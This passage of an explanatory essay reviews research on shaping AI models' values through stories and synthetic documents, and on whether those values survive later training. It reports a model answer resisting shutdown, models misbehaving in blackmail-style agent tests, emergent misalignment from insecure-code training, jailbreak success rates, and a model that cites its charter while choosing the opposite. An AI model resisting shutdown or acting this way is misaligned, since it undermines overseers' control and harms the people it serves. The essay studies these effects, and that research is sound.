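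Ordinary training also contains far more text. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) cites an estimate implying that Books3, a book collection Meta used to train its Llama models, held about 60,000 works of fiction. At 80,000 words each, that would be 4.8 billion words, several hundred times the seven million or so in the main set of university stories. The characters in a real library also have thousands of different habits, few of which would consistently belong to the helpful ones. Simple habits survived when the researchers mixed their stories with ordinary conversations, but much less of the characters' behaviour carried over when they trained the base model on a mixture more like pretraining text.

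Limited evidence suggests that something similar happens at full scale. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced particular answers by a model. For an answer in which the Assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

### An author with many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a chat model might take after a person in a story. It sets out an idea that had been circulating for some years, that a language model is like an author who can write many characters. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, a model has to represent what each of them wants. The model learns many such characters, or *personas*, in pretraining,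 and later training selects one, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, one can predict what a chat model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

*The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially gives a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful, 8% that it is careless and 2% that it is malicious. It then trains on an example in which the Assistant puts a security hole in a program without being asked. If a careful Assistant would do this 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 60%, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 20%, 53% and 27%. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code become broadly malicious. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three might write it 90% of the time, and the probabilities would not change. Marks and colleagues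 compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which makes the child a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which makes the child a good actor. When researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious.

By the same reasoning, training a model to write a story about Reese on request should make it a better writer, not make it dislike spreadsheets. An Assistant that loved spreadsheets and one that hated them would both write the story, so the example is not evidence for either. For this reason, *Story Imprinting* says that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. It adds that no character from pretraining is likely to start talking about bees whenever somebody says "don't".

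The results fit the theory better if training can change the characters a model has learned as well as select among them. Stories in which helpful people talk about bees would then change what the model expects of helpful people in general, including the Assistant. Marks and colleagues leave some room for this. They don't claim that the theory explains everything a chat model does, and they describe a case in which traits pass in the other direction, with the Assistant's preferences affecting what the model writes for the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task Claude likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model wrote the result that led to the task it liked 88% of the time, and the other result 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

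Some independent evidence supports the part of the theory that both accounts need. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in that of chat models, and that later training therefore reorganises this ability but doesn't create it. The spread from spreadsheets to logic puzzles also fits the idea of the Assistant as a kind of person, since someone who enjoys one might well enjoy the other.

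Marks and colleagues recommend that developers train models on stories about admirable AI systems, as Kutasov's team did. But in preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. If that result holds up, a kind and knowledgeable person in a story could be as good a role model as a kind AI, and a rude character of either sort would be a poor one, even if they behaved well in important situations.

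## The Charter experiments: whether lessons from documents survive later training

After training a model on documents or stories, a developer will train it on many other things, some of which may conflict with what it learned from them. In September 2026, Baines and colleagues reported experiments on how much of the documents' lesson remains after this later training. They tested models of up to 110 billion parameters, with up to a billion tokens of documents.

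### A voyage that fits two motives

The Charter experiments take place in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One kind of clerk follows a charter with seven clauses for choosing a crew. To qualify, a crew must be at least as skilled as the voyage is difficult, must have made fewer than three voyages that week, and must hold any specialty the voyage requires. The clerk picks the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, breaking ties by longest wait, then most deferrals that quarter, then lowest registry number. The charter never mentions money. The other kind of clerk picks the cheapest crew, which maximises profit because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

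In one training example, a voyage needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and pays 700 coins. Five crews apply, all with the right specialty.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the right answer for either clerk because it is the cheapest crew and the only one skilled enough, so the example doesn't show which motive is at work. If Kest charged 160 coins more, its quote would be 565 and the profit-seeking clerk would choose Uvara, while the charter would still require Kest. Only a voyage where the two motives lead to different choices can distinguish the clerks.

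For each motive, language models wrote about 47.5 million tokens of documents from the invented world, such as manuals, incident reports and newspaper articles. In one charter document, an auditor explains to her professional network why a clerk must not consider how close a crew is to the quay. In one profit document, a blogger explains why clerks add up the whole quote instead of looking at the daily rate. One model was trained on four passes through the charter documents (190 million tokens), another on four passes through the profit documents, and a comparison model only on ordinary text.

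All three models then trained on ordinary sample conversations, followed by 8,192 examples of assigning crews. Each example's answer was one line naming the crew, without a reason. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives lead to different crews.

### What 164 examples undid

When every training example fitted both motives, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read the profit documents. The comparison model followed the charter 37% of the time. The documents therefore settled which motive the model acted on.

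The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with voyages on which the motives conflict and the clerk takes the cheapest crew. The model that had read the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

| Model, and amount of charter text | Followed the charter: examples fit both motives | Same, without charter text | Followed the charter: 2% of examples favour profit | Same, without charter text |
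|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion | 89% | not tested | 17% | not tested |

After training on the 164 examples, the two Gemma models no longer benefited from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air still scored 8 points higher than its comparison model, but training it on five times as much document text raised its score only from 13% to 17%. The documents had no effect from the start on a smaller model with four billion parameters.

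The 164 examples were only 2% of the total, but the other 98% contained no information about the clerk's motive, and all 164 supported the same conclusion. They would have been persuasive without any documents too. When the researchers gave the comparison model 164 examples favouring the charter, it went from following the charter 37% of the time to 77%. The experiment shows that a few direct examples outweigh a great deal of reading, but the model's change in behaviour was not obviously a mistake, since a sensible new employee who saw the firm choose profit in every real conflict might also decide that the charter was for show.

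This would still worry a developer, because training data is bound to contain some bad examples. Baines and colleagues also tried a mix in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. This also removed most of the documents' effect, although a learner could take evenly divided examples to mean that either choice was acceptable.

The profit documents had a more lasting effect. After training on 164 examples favouring the charter, the model that had read the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and followed the charter 38% of the time. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed in both directions, but this model still leaned slightly towards profit. Pretraining may have contributed to this preference, since much ordinary writing about business assumes that firms want to keep costs down.

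Training on the 164 examples also made the model more sensitive to price. The crew required by the charter usually cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When the researchers raised that ratio, a model trained only on examples that fitted both motives kept following the charter. After training on the 164 examples, it followed the charter less often as the ratio rose.

Training changed how the models behaved, but the change did not show up when the researchers questioned them. They gave a multiple-choice quiz on the clauses to two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one trained with the 164 examples and one without. They also asked both how they would choose a crew, and whether an order should go to a supplier who was owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. The two versions scored almost the same throughout. Ryle's chess player could similarly recite every maxim while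 playing badly. The researchers also tried reminding the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to follow the charter during the test, which helped only when the reminder included the full list of rules.

### Rules that the examples never showed

A developer cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, and hopes that documents will cover the rest. To test whether they do, the researchers used documents that covered all seven clauses, but made sure that two of them, the weekly limit and the rule about deferrals, never decided the outcome in a training example. This time every example followed the charter where it conflicted with profit.

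All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, including those that had read nothing about the charter. On voyages that depended on the other two clauses, reading the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. GLM-4.5-Air's gain is substantial, but it still broke the rules nearly half the time.

Part of the gain came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half the documents contain a worked case. In one memo, four crews are tied at 14 voyages and 18 days of waiting, so the voyage goes to Pearltide, which has the most deferrals. The researchers replaced these documents for the two clauses with the same amount of general description. The gain shrank "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma, though it is unclear whether these are the shares lost or the shares kept.

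A simpler comparison, on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, removed the worked cases for every clause and used examples that fitted both motives. Adherence to the charter was 65% with worked cases, 37% without them and 22% with no charter documents, so the worked cases accounted for about two-thirds of the documents' effect. The general descriptions also contained small illustrations, such as one explaining that a crew with three deferrals comes ahead of a crew with one, so description alone may achieve less than these figures suggest.

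The difference resembles the one between the Xerox technicians' stories, which tied each lesson to a particular machine, and the company's bulletins. It also matters for Anthropic's method, because a story about a well-behaved AI is a kind of worked case. Anthropic's stories may work partly because they show the conduct as well as explain it.

A second experiment used an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends in two semicolons. The documents described eight rules, but the later examples demonstrated only four of them. Before training on the examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules in 75% of the tests designed for them. After 1,024 examples, it used them in 50%. The smallest model fell from 48% to 9%. The examples didn't contradict these rules, but they were hundreds of programs that worked without them.

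Meanwhile, the models got better at solving programming problems, including those whose reference solutions used the missing rules, because they found solutions that didn't use them. A developer who checked only whether the programs worked might have concluded that the models had learned all eight rules.

### Practice in place of examples

The researchers also replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model earned a reward for choosing the right crew. This required a model that could reason before answering, so they took the changes that training on the charter documents had made to a base model and added them to the finished chat model, Gemma 4 26B.

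All the training voyages were consistent with both motives. Baines and colleagues report that the model with the charter documents had a 34% advantage over the one without them after supervised training and an 8% advantage after reinforcement learning, when both models preferred the cheapest crew. But their full results for supervised training are 40% with the documents and 20% without, a difference of 20 points, so the advantage may have shrunk less than they say.

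The difference may arise because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, as long as it earns the reward. Here, acting on either motive earned it. Before this training, the model with the charter documents chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, 32% against 26%.

When the model could reason first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning slightly reduced. Sometimes the model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and used the rules to narrow the choice, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

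### Cream cheese and contrary examples

An earlier study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), had more encouraging results. Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues trained models first on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's description of how a model should behave, and then on examples of the behaviour. Baines and colleagues repeated two of the study's experiments.

In one, the documents link a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. The model then trains on examples of preferring cream cheese, and the researchers test whether it has come to favour affordable things or American things in general. Documents about America could make a model more pro-American by themselves, so the researchers looked for an effect that appeared only when documents and examples came together:

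effect = both − examples only − documents only + neither

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 20% of the time without the examples or the documents, 25% with only the examples, 30% with only the documents and 50% with both. The combined effect, beyond what each adds alone, is 50 − 25 − 30 + 20 = 15 points. Baines and colleagues tested two sets of documents on each of six models, for 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been due to chance. The model with the strongest effect for affordability, 20 points, showed almost none for America.

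The other experiment measured harmful behaviour by AI agents, of the kind the blackmail scenario tests for. The chat model Qwen2.5-32B originally misbehaved 67% of the time. After training on about 10,000 good examples, it misbehaved 44% of the time, or only 6% if it had first been trained on the documents. When 2% of the examples showed bad behaviour instead, the rates were 65% without the documents and 31% with them. When 20% were bad, the model trained on the documents was back at 67%. Another model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

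The documents therefore gave more protection here than in the charter experiments, although the models were smaller than GLM-4.5-Air. This is probably because the remaining 98% of the examples supported the documents by showing the desired conduct with reasoning, whereas the clerk's examples were neutral and gave no reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues had also tested contrary examples and reported greater resistance. Baines and colleagues point out that the graph for this result starts with the documents-first model misbehaving about 50% of the time, while the paper elsewhere gives 5% for the same conditions. The lower figure matches the models Li's team released. A model that already misbehaves half the time has little room to get worse, so the graph makes the documents look more protective than they were.

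### Three thousand documents about animals

Lessons can also fade when nothing contradicts them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents describing institutions that got better results by considering animals' welfare. The documents never tell the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained another copy of the model on questions with compassionate answers, then trained both copies further on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals. A language model then judged their answers to 26 questions, such as dilemmas in farming and wildlife management.

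| Unrelated conversations in later training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The 36-point lead of the copy trained on documents fell to 6 points and then vanished. The comparison was unfair because the documents supplied 5.1 million tokens of training and the answers only 0.19 million. Test scores also depend on skill at answering questions, which probably explains why the copy trained on answers improved after training unrelated to animals. The drop from 76.8% to 47.9% in the copy trained on documents is therefore better evidence of forgetting than the disappearance of the gap.

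Some of the lesson lasted longer. Documents that never mentioned people also made the model more compassionate towards people than documents about building dense cities did, and that difference survived the later training.

In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised training greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning did not, the reverse of the pattern in the charter experiments. However, the tasks were very different. Brazilek and Tidmarsh rewarded general helpfulness, which a model can achieve without giving up its concern for animals, while the clerk's rewards were for the decisions that the charter governed.

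Tice and colleagues had found that such lessons survived supervised training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the disagreement, since their documents went into a finished chat model and Tice's went into a base model. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh write that they also started from a base model in the experiment that compared the two kinds of later training. The quantity of text may matter more, since even the smaller amount that Tice's study added late was 500 million tokens, about 100 times as much as the animal documents.

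### Values from the first token

If the problem is that the documents come too late, a developer could spread the lesson throughout pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments into about a tenth of a three-billion-parameter model's pretraining documents. In each comment, a character reflects in the first person on the text so far and cites the relevant articles of its written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the 500 billion tokens of training text.

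One version of the model was trained on these comments from the beginning of pretraining, and another only at the end. The researchers then trained both versions on 300,000 conversations and tested them on moral dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that somebody has faked the results of a trial for a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can still get the drug.

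Training on the comments early made the model choose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. Training on them late was no better than leaving them out. In a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, the reduction from early comments was only about 4 points. For resisting *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, late comments worked as well as early ones or slightly better.

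Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that documents still worked when a model was trained on them only near the end of pretraining, though Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe this late placement as somewhat less effective. Tice's documents described AI systems facing choices like those in the test, whereas Minder's comments were reactions to ordinary web pages. Minder's model therefore had to apply the values in those comments to an AI's dilemmas, which may take longer to learn.

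Minder and colleagues then trained their models on 60,000 chemistry lessons. Every version became worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but the versions trained on the comments early kept their lead. The success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety conversations into the chemistry lessons prevented nearly all the damage. The chemistry lessons, like the unrelated conversations in the animal study, did not contradict the model's values, so the result doesn't show how well those values would hold up against 164 well-chosen counterexamples.

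The early comments' benefit on the dilemmas also depended on later training. Most of it was lost when the 300,000 conversations gave ordinary answers to the same questions instead of using the comments' reflective voice. In a test similar to the one with the missing charter clauses, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article 21% as often as it did after training on the full set. It had evidently learned about the article in pretraining, though citing an article is easier than obeying it.

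The models were too small for realistic tests of agent behavior, and they often hedged when asked for an opinion. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities a model gave to each option. This measures which option a model favors, but not what it would do over a long task.

### Harder kinds of later training

Baines and colleagues describe other work that tests the same question under stronger pressure. In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Desiree Cho and colleagues found that documents based on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist active pressure or when supervised training had introduced a conflict. In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when a model later learned to reason, and they found no clear improvement on realistic conversations or agentic tasks.

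Anthropic's documents did keep their effect through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded the same conduct. The charter experiments are also limited because most of the results come from a single training run per condition, and choosing crews is much simpler than behaving well. Baines and colleagues copied public methods and expect that the leading companies have better ones. Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether values learned from the first token of training survive reinforcement learning.
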